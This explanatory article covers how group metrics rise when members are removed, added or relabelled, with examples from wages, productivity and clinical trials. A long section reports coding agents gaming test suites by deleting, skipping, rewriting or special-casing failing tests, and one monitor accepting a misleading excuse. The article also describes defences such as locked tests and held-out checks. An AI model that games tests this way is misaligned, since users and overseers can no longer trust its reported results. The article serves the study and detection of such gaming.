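# Optimizers that improve a group metric by changing who belongs to the group

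## How an average changes when its members change

A group metric is a single number computed from the scores of all the members of a group. Examples include the mean mark of a school class, the survival rate of a hospital's patients, and the share of its tests that a piece of software passes. A member is anything the metric counts, such as a pupil, a patient, a test, a website user, or one run of an AI system on a benchmark. A group metric can go up because the members do better, or because the group has lost some low-scoring members or gained some high-scoring ones. A reader who has only the number cannot tell which happened.

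The ambiguity becomes a problem when an optimizer acts on the metric. An optimizer is anything that chooses actions to raise a metric, such as a training algorithm that adjusts an AI model, an AI agent working on a task, or an institution with a target to meet, like a school that the government ranks by exam results. An optimizer that can affect who belongs to the group can raise the score without helping anyone. A membership change is any addition, removal or relabelling that alters which members count. A composition effect is the part of a metric's change that comes from who counts rather than from how each member fares.

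Composition effects also occur when nobody is optimizing anything. Conversable Economist's *The bad news about the big jump in average hourly wages* (2020) explains the term with American wage figures for April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. Beach (2020), in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*, reported for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that average hourly earnings on private payrolls rose by $1.34 that month, to $30.01, after a gain of 15 cents in March. The economy lost 20.5 million jobs in April, 7.7 million of them in leisure and hospitality. Beach attributed the jump in average earnings to the disproportionate number of low-paid workers who had gone off the payrolls, though some people did get a raise.

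### Dropping one member

Take a group of n members with mean m, so that their scores add up to nm. Remove a member whose score is y. The other n − 1 members have scores that add up to nm − y, and their mean is (nm − y)/(n − 1). Subtract the old mean m and what remains is

change in the mean = (m − y)/(n − 1)

Five pupils with marks of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 have a mean of 7. Removing the pupil who got 4 raises the mean by (7 − 4)/4 = 0.75, to 7.75. Adding a member with score y to a group of n members with mean m changes the mean by (y − m)/(n + 1).

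Removing a member raises a group's mean if that member is below it and lowers the mean if the member is above it. Removing a mark of 6 therefore raises the mean of a class that averages 7, but lowers the mean of a class that averages 5. The effect shrinks as the group grows: removing a member three points below the mean raises it by 0.75 in a group of five and by 0.01 in a group of 301. An optimizer can still change the mean of a large group substantially by repeating the removal, because somebody is below the mean as long as the scores differ. In the class of five that averages 7, repeatedly dropping the lowest mark raises the mean to 7.75, 8.33, 9 and finally 10, when only one pupil is left, without any pupil having learned anything.

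The same rule applies to pass rates, which are averages where each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0. A program that passes 90 of 100 tests has a pass rate of 90%. Deleting one failing test raises the rate to 90/99, or 90.9%, and deleting all ten raises it to 100%.

By the same formula, removing a member changes the mean by exactly as much as raising that member's score to the average of everyone else. If the weakest pupil had improved from 4 to 7.75, the class of five would also have averaged 7.75. An optimizer that maximizes only the mean therefore has no reason to choose a year of extra teaching over removing the pupil from the register, and removing the pupil is usually easier.

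### Stayers, entrants and leavers

Real groups gain and lose members at the same time, while the scores of those who remain also change. Economists who study productivity have long faced this problem, because an industry's productivity is an average over its firms, weighted by their size. Between any two dates, some firms open, some close and the rest become more or less productive. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, derived a way to separate the effects of entry, exit and changes among surviving firms, and it works for any mean.

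Call the members who are present at both dates stayers, those present only before leavers, and those present only after entrants. Before the change, the group consists of stayers and leavers. If the leavers make up a share x of it, the overall mean is (1 − x) times the stayers' mean plus x times the leavers' mean. Write S₁ and X₁ for those two means and rearrange, and the overall mean before is

M₁ = S₁ + x(X₁ − S₁)

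Afterwards the group consists of stayers and entrants. With e for the entrants' share and S₂ and E₂ for the means at that date,

M₂ = S₂ + e(E₂ − S₂)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the three-part split:

M₂ − M₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + e(E₂ − S₂) + x(S₁ − X₁)

The first part is the change in the average among those who stayed, which is the change that would have occurred if nobody had joined or left. The second part is the entrants' share of the group multiplied by the amount by which the entrants' average exceeds the stayers' average, both measured after the membership change. The third part is the leavers' share multiplied by the amount by which the stayers' average exceeds the leavers' average, both measured before the membership change. The second and third parts together make up the composition effect.

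Suppose a service has ten users. Eight rate it 8 and two rate it 3, so the mean rating is 7. The company then ships an update that makes the service slightly worse for the eight, who now rate it 7.5, and so much worse for the two that they leave.

| | Users before | Mean before | Users after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Leavers | 2 | 3 | 0 | none |
| Everyone counted | 10 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 |

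The mean has risen by half a point. The stayers contribute 7.5 − 8 = −0.5, the departures contribute 0.2 × (8 − 3) = +1.0, and the second part is zero because there are no entrants. Nobody gained from the update, since the service got worse for eight people and the other two stopped using it. If those two had stayed and still rated it 3, the mean would have fallen to 6.6. As long as they left, the company could have lowered each of the other eight ratings by any amount less than one point and still reported an improvement.

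Counting the group's members does not always reveal this. Suppose the update also attracts two new users who rate the service 9. The group is back to ten users, and its mean is 7.8. The change in the mean splits into −0.5 from the stayers, 0.2 × (9 − 7.5) = +0.3 from the entrants and +1.0 from the leavers. Calculating this split requires knowing which individual users were in the group before the update.

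Earlier methods in economics used one benchmark for everybody, instead of measuring entrants against the stayers after the change and leavers against the stayers before it. The method by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan uses the mean of the whole group at the start, and the one by Griliches and Regev uses the midpoint between the group's starting and ending means. On the ten users, the starting mean gives −0.3 for the stayers and +0.8 for the departures, and the midpoint gives −0.35 and +0.85. Both pairs add up to the correct total of +0.5, but both understate the stayers' loss, since each of the eight stayers lost exactly 0.5.

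Melitz and Polanec found that the choice of benchmark also matters in real data. Labour productivity in Slovenian manufacturing rose by about 50 log points (roughly, percentage points) between 1995 and 2000. In their split, surviving firms contributed 44.9 of these points, the exit of weak firms contributed 7.7, and new firms contributed −2.3 because they were less productive than the survivors. If the starting mean is the benchmark instead, new firms appear to have contributed +9.9, but only because productivity had grown throughout the sector since 1995. A weighted average can also rise because the more productive surviving firms gain market share. Melitz and Polanec measure this effect separately, and it added 12 points in Slovenia. The effect is zero when every member counts equally, as in most of the metrics that AI developers use.

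The split doesn't show what happens to the leavers, because nobody observes a firm's score after it closes or a user's score after they leave. In the example, the two departures add 1.0 to the average whether the two who left found a better service or none at all.

### Moving a member between two groups

Moving a member from one group to another can raise the mean of both groups, even though nobody leaves the data and no score changes. For example, one group might have scores of 2 and 4, with a mean of 3, and another might have scores of 6 and 10, with a mean of 8. Moving the 6 into the first group raises that group's mean to 4. The second group then has only the 10, so its mean rises to 10.

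This is the Will Rogers phenomenon, named after a joke credited to the American comedian that migrants who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. The formulas for dropping and adding a member show why both means rise. The mean of the group that loses the member rises by (8 − 6)/1 = 2 because 6 is below it, and the mean of the group that receives the member rises by (6 − 3)/3 = 1 because 6 is above it. The same happens with any member of the higher-scoring group whose score lies between the two means. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) applied the name to cancer statistics, in which new diagnostic techniques had moved patients from one stage to another.

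The mean of all four scores together is 5.5 before and after, so pooling the groups makes the effect vanish. Averaging the two group means does not. That figure goes from 5.5 to 7, and an optimizer scored on it could earn the difference by relabelling alone. (Totals behave differently from averages when members come and go, which is why the choice between them matters so much in the design of objectives.)

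### Accidental, reinforced, chosen and legitimate exclusions

The arithmetic is the same whatever caused the membership change. The causes differ a good deal, though, and so do the remedies.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by a route its designers did not intend. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) traces it to the gap between what people care about and the proxies that training rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the well-known case of an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets. It outscored human players by an average of 20 percent without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of a badly specified reward from exploits of an environment whose limits the designers never enforced. Raising a mean by removing low scorers involves some of both,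 because the metric must rise when a member leaves and the environment must let the optimizer make that member leave.

Some removals are accidental, meaning that they raise the metric but did not happen for that reason. The April 2020 wage figures are a clear example. The ten-user example is another, if the people who shipped the update never look at the mean rating.

Now suppose that the company keeps every update that raises the mean and rolls back the rest. Updates that drive away unhappy users raise the mean, so they are kept and later updates build on them. Over time, this selection process reinforces the removal of people the service serves badly, even though no one at the company wants to drive users away. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides useful terms for this. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise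 performance. For example, in a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks, the incentive to drive users away is present if some types of user are harder to predict than others. An incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm behaves as though it were absent, for instance because the algorithm doesn't account for the later effects of its actions. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would come to act on it, and pursued if the learner actually does.

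Researchers built a small test to show how an incentive can pass from hidden to revealed. A program predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its error is smallest if it predicts zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable on the next round. The program can therefore accept a larger error now to make its future task easier. Under ordinary training, it almost never learned to do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, learners often did learn to do it, although the measure of performance was the same. The test is a toy, built so that any revealed incentive would show, and the program makes its task easier without removing any members. But it shows that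 a designer can turn a harmless incentive into an active one by changing only the training method and leaving the metric alone.

A removal is chosen when an agent makes it because it has worked out that doing so would raise the score. According to Rogero, simple learning algorithms found their exploits more or less by accident and training then reinforced them, whereas recent AI agents often reason explicitly about how to fool the grader. He cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included a written rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model's explanation therefore may not be enough to determine which kind of removal it made. The kinds can also overlap, because training can reinforce a chosen removal that succeeds.

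People also choose which data to remove. *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors* (Bakker and Wicherts, 2014) cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 38% admitted deciding whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on their results. The paper's own study suggests that an openly reported exclusion is, by itself, little reason to distrust a result. Articles that disclosed removing outliers had no weaker evidence and no more reporting errors than articles that disclosed no removals. However, in 41% of the articles that disclosed none, the sample sizes did not match the statistics.

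Some members should never have been counted. A broken test can fail correct work, and a patient can enter a clinical trial by mistake. In *Post-randomisation exclusions*, Fergusson, Aaron and colleagues (2002) asked when investigators may drop patients already assigned to a treatment. One trial of drugs for cardiac arrest in hospital left out fifty patients whose hearts had stopped before they arrived. Fergusson and colleagues argue that such exclusions need not bias the result, provided that an independent committee reviews every patient without knowing who received which treatment or how anyone fared, and relies only on facts that were true before the assignment.

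Those conditions amount to asking, whenever a group shrinks, whether the excluded member would still have been excluded if it had scored well. The fifty cardiac patients would have been, since patients whose hearts stopped at home were ineligible even if they survived. The two departed users would not have been, because happy users would have stayed. An accidental removal can fail this check as badly as a deliberate one, because the check doesn't depend on motive. It doesn't depend on the size of the composition effect either. Removing a broken test that every program fails is right, even though it raises the pass rate.

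A rule that discards extreme values makes membership depend on a person's score, even if nobody means to cheat, because the same person with a middling score would have stayed in. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, showed that when researchers apply such a rule separately within each condition of an experiment, the false positive rate can reach 43%. Applying the same cutoff to everyone helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. If a treatment really does produce more high scores, a common upper cutoff removes more scores from the treated group and shrinks the measured difference.

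Even an acceptable exclusion can change what a metric measures. Fergusson and colleagues describe a trial of an influenza drug that enrolled 629 people with symptoms, 255 of whom turned out not to have influenza. The drug shortened the illness by 30% among those who had influenza and by 22% among all 629. The higher figure measures the drug's effect on influenza, while the lower one measures the benefit a doctor can expect when prescribing before lab results are available. Fergusson and colleagues want the lower figure presented first, since the people without influenza also took the drug and presumably had its side effects.

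Removing problems with broken tests can skew an average if reviewers look for broken tests only where a model did poorly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that decide whether an AI model has solved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems by experienced engineers, who found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Each of these flaws is a good reason to exclude a problem, but the audit covered only problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved, so it did not check the tests for problems on which the model did well.

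If OpenAI had deleted the 82 flawed problems, a model that had failed all of them and scored 80.9%, the best result at the time, would have risen to about 97%. The best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months. The real jump would probably be smaller, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible and showed signs of having seen material about them in training. A blind reviewer would remove those too, which would lower the score. OpenAI deleted nothing and stopped reporting the benchmark. When it later audited a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, it also looked for tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers name this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A search limited to problems that models fail is unlikely to find this kind of error.

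## Coding agents that delete, skip or rewrite failing tests

A software test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. A test of an addition function might call it with 2 and 3, and fail unless the answer is 5. A project's test suite is all of its tests, often thousands. Programmers run it after changing the code to see whether the change works and whether it broke anything else.

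Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code with little supervision, run the test suite for the same reason. Their users also depend on it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that once agents write more code than any developer can review, the test suite is the only check left.

"All tests pass" is a group metric whose members are the tests. Each test scores 1 or 0, and the suite passes when the lowest score is 1. Removing a test can never make a passing suite fail, whereas removing a member can lower a mean. An agent whose only goal is a passing suite therefore risks nothing by removing tests, even if it doesn't know which ones fail. It can usually remove them because writing and updating tests is part of its job.

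### Four ways to get a clean report without fixing the bug

Suppose a bug makes 3 of the 100 tests in a suite fail. Fixing the bug would make all 100 pass, but the agent can also make the failures disappear without fixing it.

| What the agent does | Passed | Failed | Skipped | Where a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 97 | 3 | 0 | |
| Deletes the three tests | 97 | 0 | 0 | Test files, total number of tests |
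| Marks them as skipped | 97 | 0 | 3 | Test files, number of skipped tests |
| Runs only the other 97 | 97 | 0 | 0 | Command or settings file, total number of tests |
| Rewrites what they check | 100 | 0 | 0 | Test files |

Testing tools normally let programmers skip tests. A programmer might mark a test as skipped because it needs a Windows machine, and the tool then lists the test without running it or counting it as a failure. Programmers also routinely run only some of the tests, to avoid waiting for thousands of them after editing one line. Running a subset doesn't change the test files, so a reviewer who looks only for edits to the tests will find none.

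Rewriting a test means changing the result it requires. If the buggy function returns 6 for 2 + 3, the agent can change the 5 in the test to a 6. In the previous section's terms, this replaces one member of the group with another that has the same name. The suite still has 100 tests, so counting them doesn't reveal the change.

An agent scored on the pass rate can also raise it by adding trivial tests that pass. Adding 100 of them to this suite raises the rate from 97% to 98.5%. If the agent is instead scored on whether all tests pass, adding tests doesn't help while any test still fails.

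All of these changes can be legitimate. A developer who removes a feature should also remove its tests, and a test with a mistake in it needs correcting. We can apply the check from the previous section and ask whether the test would have been removed even if it had been passing. Tests of a removed feature would have been, but the three tests above would have stayed.

### When no tests are left

If an agent deletes all 100 tests in a suite, "all tests pass" is true, because any statement about every member of an empty group is true. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and programming languages follow the same convention. Python's `all` function, for example, returns `True` for an empty list. The pass rate, however, is 0/0, which is undefined, so whoever writes a testing tool has to decide how to treat an empty run.

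Pytest, a popular testing tool for Python, is designed not to report success when it finds no tests to run. It returns an exit code of 5, and automated systems treat any exit code other than 0 as a failure. Jest, a testing tool for JavaScript, also fails by default when it finds no tests, but its `passWithNoTests` option makes the run succeed. This option is convenient for a project with many packages, some of which have no tests yet, but an agent that can edit the project's settings can also switch it on.

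These safeguards catch only the extreme case, in which pytest finds no tests. Pytest still returns exit code 0 if the suite contains a single trivial test, or if every test carries a skip mark, because it found tests and none of them failed. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of how past sessions affect agents' behaviour, describes a stricter scorer. It runs only the final test and a frozen copy of the agent's code in an isolated directory, with pytest's skipping feature turned off.

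### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, because a passing test suite may mean that the agent fixed the bug. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, avoids this problem by making an honest pass impossible. The researchers took 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug-fixing tasks described above, and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written task descriptions.

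Each problem has two altered versions. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value. One task, for example, asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that meet certain conditions. For the range 10 to 20 the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different result. On the SWE-bench problems, the researchers ran each altered test against the known correct solution and against unchanged code, and discarded the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the researchers did not run this check on its problems.

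The agents could read and edit the test files, and had up to ten attempts, with feedback on failed tests after each. Their instructions were to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated on between 39% and 70% of the one-off SWE-bench problems.

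The difference between the two benchmarks has several possible causes. SWE-bench problems involve many files, while LiveCodeBench problems involve only one, and the agents also had a fuller set of tools on SWE-bench. When the researchers varied the tools on SWE-bench, agents cheated more with the fuller set. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, since agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy problems than on those of hard ones.

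### Which kinds of cheating involve the tests

*ImpossibleBench* sorts the cheating into four methods, and only one of them changes the tests. In the other three, the agent leaves the test file alone and writes code that defeats it:

- It recognises the specific test and returns the answer that the test requires.
- It keeps a count of calls, so that the same question gets a different answer the second time.
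- It redefines what "equal" means, so that every comparison succeeds.

GPT-5 used the last method on a test that required one value to equal two different strings. It submitted correct solutions five times, and each failed the test. It then wrapped the value in a new type of object that counts as equal to any string.

On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, modifying tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's models used all four methods, each for more than 14% of their cheating. Another AI model classified the cheating by method, so these shares are approximate.

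The paper opens with a developer's complaint that an AI assistant had "just casually deleted my test file", but it counts deletions together with all other changes to tests. Its detailed example in that category is a rewrite. Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly fixed a bug in a machine-learning library, then encountered an altered test that required two identical things to be different. It reversed the test's condition and disclosed this in its final summary.

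That example shows why the rates are hard to interpret. The altered tests are wrong, and a careful reviewer would want to correct them even if they were passing. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object in *EvilGenie* that many of the recorded cases are corrections of a faulty test, which would arguably be desirable if the instructions had not forbidden them. The rates therefore measure how often agents break an explicit rule to get a passing suite, not how often they remove a correct test to hide a bug, which is more harmful.

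### Hiding the tests, locking them, and asking nicely

*ImpossibleBench* also tested several defences. Hiding the tests from the agents reduced cheating almost to zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from solutions general enough to satisfy an unexpected test. But the agents also solved fewer of the original problems. A likely reason is that tests contain information that the task description leaves out, like the unmentioned function name that OpenAI's audit found.

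Making the tests read-only restored most of the lost performance on the original problems. The agents could read the tests, but the researchers undid any edits before scoring, so modifying tests no longer worked. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not stop agents from writing code that recognises the test.

Both defences give the scorer a fixed list of the members that count, which the optimizer cannot alter. This rules out composition effects because every original test counts in its original form, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent passes those tests honestly.

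Stricter instructions can reduce cheating, but how much depends on the task. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification, pass all tests and leave the tests unmodified. The strictest told them to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not shape the code to pass it. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, the strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, was still 33%. The researchers found no statistically significant loss of performance on the original problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench problems, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

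Letting agents end a task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help worked better there for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting problems fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. This suggests that some of the cheating happened because agents had to keep submitting attempts. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

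### Catching tampering afterwards

A developer who can't lock the tests can check for tampering after the agent finishes. *EvilGenie* compares three ways of doing this on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which an agent can solve honestly. Each agent could edit every file in its directory, which held the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. For the first check, Gabor and colleagues set aside 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. The second check was a program that detects any edit to the test files, and the third used AI models as judges. People reviewed the flagged cases.

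On the 145 problems with sound tests, the two agents rarely cheated outright by writing the expected answers directly into their code. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, did so in 0.7% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 2.1%. On the other nine problems, which had faulty tests or rejected some valid answers, Codex did so in four of nine runs and Claude Code in three of nine.

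Held-out tests were an imperfect check on the submissions. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking, and three relied on rules of thumb that happened to fit the visible cases. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Three flawed Claude Code solutions passed both the visible and held-out tests because the benchmark's cases were not varied enough to expose the flaws.

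The AI judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught all the reward hacking and wrongly flagged one honest submission. On the nine troublesome problems, it missed two cases and wrongly flagged two. Judging larger projects is harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted an agent's explanation that its change preserved "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop preferring the old option names.

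Edit detection flagged six runs on the problems with sound tests, all by Google's Gemini CLI, and none of the edits turned a wrong solution into a passing one. In one run the agent removed the test script's time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script. In the other five it deleted the script after every test had passed, so a count of deleted tests would have included all five as tampering. Gabor and colleagues think that Gemini had learned in training to clean up its own test files. One of these five runs began with a plan to remove the test file at the end.

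Each method misses something that another can catch. The judges in *EvilGenie* were shown the problem and the final solution but not the test cases, so they could not detect a deleted or rewritten test. Edit detection flags every such change but misses solutions with hard-coded answers. Changes to the visible tests do not affect held-out tests, so if an agent deletes a failing test and leaves the bug, a held-out test of the same behaviour still fails.

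### Suites that stay intact and still mislead

The tests an agent can see are only a sample of what its program should do, so passing all of them, even with the suite untouched, may be weak evidence that the program works. Zhao and colleagues measured this with 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on the held-out tests were often much lower. The 90th-percentile gap between the two rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

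An agent asked to write a compiler instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier, the same run had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

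Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong because, by their own account, deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together, which is ordinary bad programming. Showing agents more of the combined tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

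The agent's motive may not matter for measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, whatever the model understood. Its examples include models that modified tests or scoring code during evaluations by METR, a research organisation that assesses AI models.

### Results for newer models

The models in *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* date from 2025 or earlier. More recent results vary enormously between models and set-ups.

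*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 600 runs on impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026, 120 for each of five models. The instructions told every agent not to modify the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs but never touched the test file, so locking the tests would not have changed its rate. It had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers asked it about hypothetical dilemmas. All 600 runs cost about $14, so the tasks were probably much smaller than those in SWE-bench.

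*The Memory Trap* ran newer Claude models on 348 of the *ImpossibleBench* problems, with and without a memory of earlier, harmless sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests in 68% of sessions with the memory and 21% without it. For Claude Fable 5, the rates were 14% and 11%. A low rate in a fresh session is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave after weeks of working with the same user.

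Anthropic also runs its own evaluation with impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of the problems, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45%, or 37.5% with the discouraging prompt. These rates cover every kind of cheating, so they can't be compared directly with rates of test modification.

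### What agents do to tests in real projects

Agents also submit pull requests, or proposed changes, to public software projects, whose maintainers can accept or reject them. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Of these, 472 changed tests. The researchers classified 3 of the 472 (0.6%) as removing tests. Most of the others added tests, modified them, or did both.

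The figure of three probably understates how much the agents removed. Across all 472 pull requests they removed 123 test files, 76 of them in two pull requests. A pull request that adds some tests and drops others may also fall into a different category. But a removed file may only mean the project reorganised its tests.

Rewriting was far more common. In 30% of the 472, the agent adapted existing tests to its change. Many of these tests compare a program's output with a stored copy of the expected output, and the agent had regenerated the copy. This is correct when the output was supposed to change. But a regenerated copy matches whatever the program now produces, so the test passes whether or not the change is right.

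Some of the new tests were just as uninformative. One agent added a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version already took only about 0.04 milliseconds. Qi and colleagues reran the tests from 28 accepted pull requests on the code from before each change, and for 17 of the pull requests, every test passed. Tests like these make a suite look more thorough without checking whether the change improved the code.

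A broader comparison suggests that agents delete tests less often than people do. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 accepted pull requests in 391 Java projects, comparing those of the same size within the same project. Among pull requests that changed only tests, they estimate that in a typical project, 4.6% of those involving agents deleted a test, against 8.1% of those by people alone. The difference was smaller for tests of code that the pull request also changed. Agents and people often have legitimate reasons to delete tests. The paper cites earlier research on Java programs, which found that developers delete failing tests more often than they repair them, usually because the code under test no longer exists.

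Milanese and colleagues also looked for modified tests that had lost every explicit check. Such a test still runs and still counts, but can fail only if the program crashes. Agents' pull requests did this to 0.79% of the tests they modified, and people's pull requests did it to 0.49%. The cases cluster in a few projects, and some may be harmless, because a programmer can move a check into a shared helper function. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

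Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, looked at accepted Java pull requests in which an agent changed tests but didn't increase the share of its own new code that the tests run, although there was room to do so. In this group, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. But the group contains a few dozen pull requests at most, selected because their test changes achieved little.

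### Why the two kinds of figure are so far apart

The 76% rate in the laboratory and the 0.6% rate in real projects can both be correct, because the agents faced different kinds of tasks. In every *ImpossibleBench* task, the agent must either cheat or fail. In ordinary work, an agent can usually make a failing test pass by fixing the code. Performance fixes give it even less reason to cheat, since the slow program typically passes its tests already. The agent has a reason to remove a test only if its own change breaks something.

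The studies also count different acts. The laboratory rate includes every method of cheating, and GPT-5 often used methods that don't change the tests. The figure from Qi and colleagues counts only test removal, whether or not it was justified. It doesn't include rewritten tests, and it can't include cases where the agent ran only some of the tests, which may leave no trace in the submitted files.

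Pull requests are also an incomplete record of what agents do to tests. They show the files an agent submitted but not its earlier attempts, and a developer may have told it to restore a test before anyone else saw the work. Milanese and colleagues studied only accepted pull requests, so their sample excludes any that maintainers rejected for tampering with tests.

A hypothetical example shows how the figures could be consistent. If an agent can't honestly pass the tests in 1% of its tasks, and removes a test in half of those cases, then 0.5% of its pull requests will contain an improper removal. Neither kind of study measures how often agents face such tasks, which would require complete records of their ordinary working sessions, including every test that failed and what the agent did next.

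## Leaving out hard examples in training and in scoring

In the cases so far, agents usually removed tests against their users' wishes, but when examples are left out of a dataset, the designers often planned it. Some training methods skip the examples on which a model does worst, and some scoring rules leave out the questions a model declines to answer. These choices can be sensible, but they also let a group metric rise even if the model hasn't improved.

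### Self-paced learning

Training usually adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total loss over all the examples. The loss on one example measures how far the output is from the right answer. Training on all the examples at once can get stuck at a mediocre solution that no small adjustment improves. Starting with easy examples might avoid this, but datasets rarely come with a ranking by difficulty. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) proposed a method that chooses which examples to count while it trains.

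The method gives each example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1. If Lᵢ is the example's loss, the method looks for the weights and parameters that minimize

Σ vᵢLᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ

plus a standard term that depends only on the parameters. The first sum is the loss on the examples that count, and the second gives a credit of λ for each of them. (Kumar and colleagues write 1/K instead of λ.) One example contributes vᵢ(Lᵢ − λ) to the total. For a given model, this is smallest at vᵢ = 1 if the loss is below λ, and at vᵢ = 0 if the loss is above λ. The method therefore keeps an example only if its loss is below λ.

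Without the credit, each example would contribute vᵢLᵢ. Losses are normally zero or more, so dropping every example would minimize the total, bringing it to zero even for an untrained model. Minimizing the average loss of the kept examples instead would leave only the easiest one, just as the class of five ended up with one pupil.

If four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 3, and λ is 1, then keeping the first three gives 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, keeping all four gives 4.6 − 4 = 0.6, and keeping none gives 0. The method drops the fourth example, which lowers the average loss of the kept examples from 1.15 to 0.53 before the model changes.

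Self-paced learning leaves out hard examples only temporarily. Kumar and colleagues set λ so that the first round kept more than half of the examples, then multiplied it by 1.3 each round until every example counted. The last round is ordinary training on the full dataset from a better starting point, so the final comparison with the standard method has no composition effect. In 40 experiments on grouping nouns that refer to the same thing, self-paced learning reached a significantly better objective 11 times and a worse one once. On a DNA classification task, it cut the test error for one protein from 35.4% to 30.8% and changed the error for the other four by at most 0.6 percentage points.

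If λ stopped rising too early, the hardest examples would stay out of training and would tend to remain hard. An example with zero weight does not affect the parameters, so the model improves on it only if training on the other examples happens to help. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, a 2015 paper, adds that the method cannot use prior knowledge about the examples, which makes it prone to overfitting.

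### What a high loss can mean

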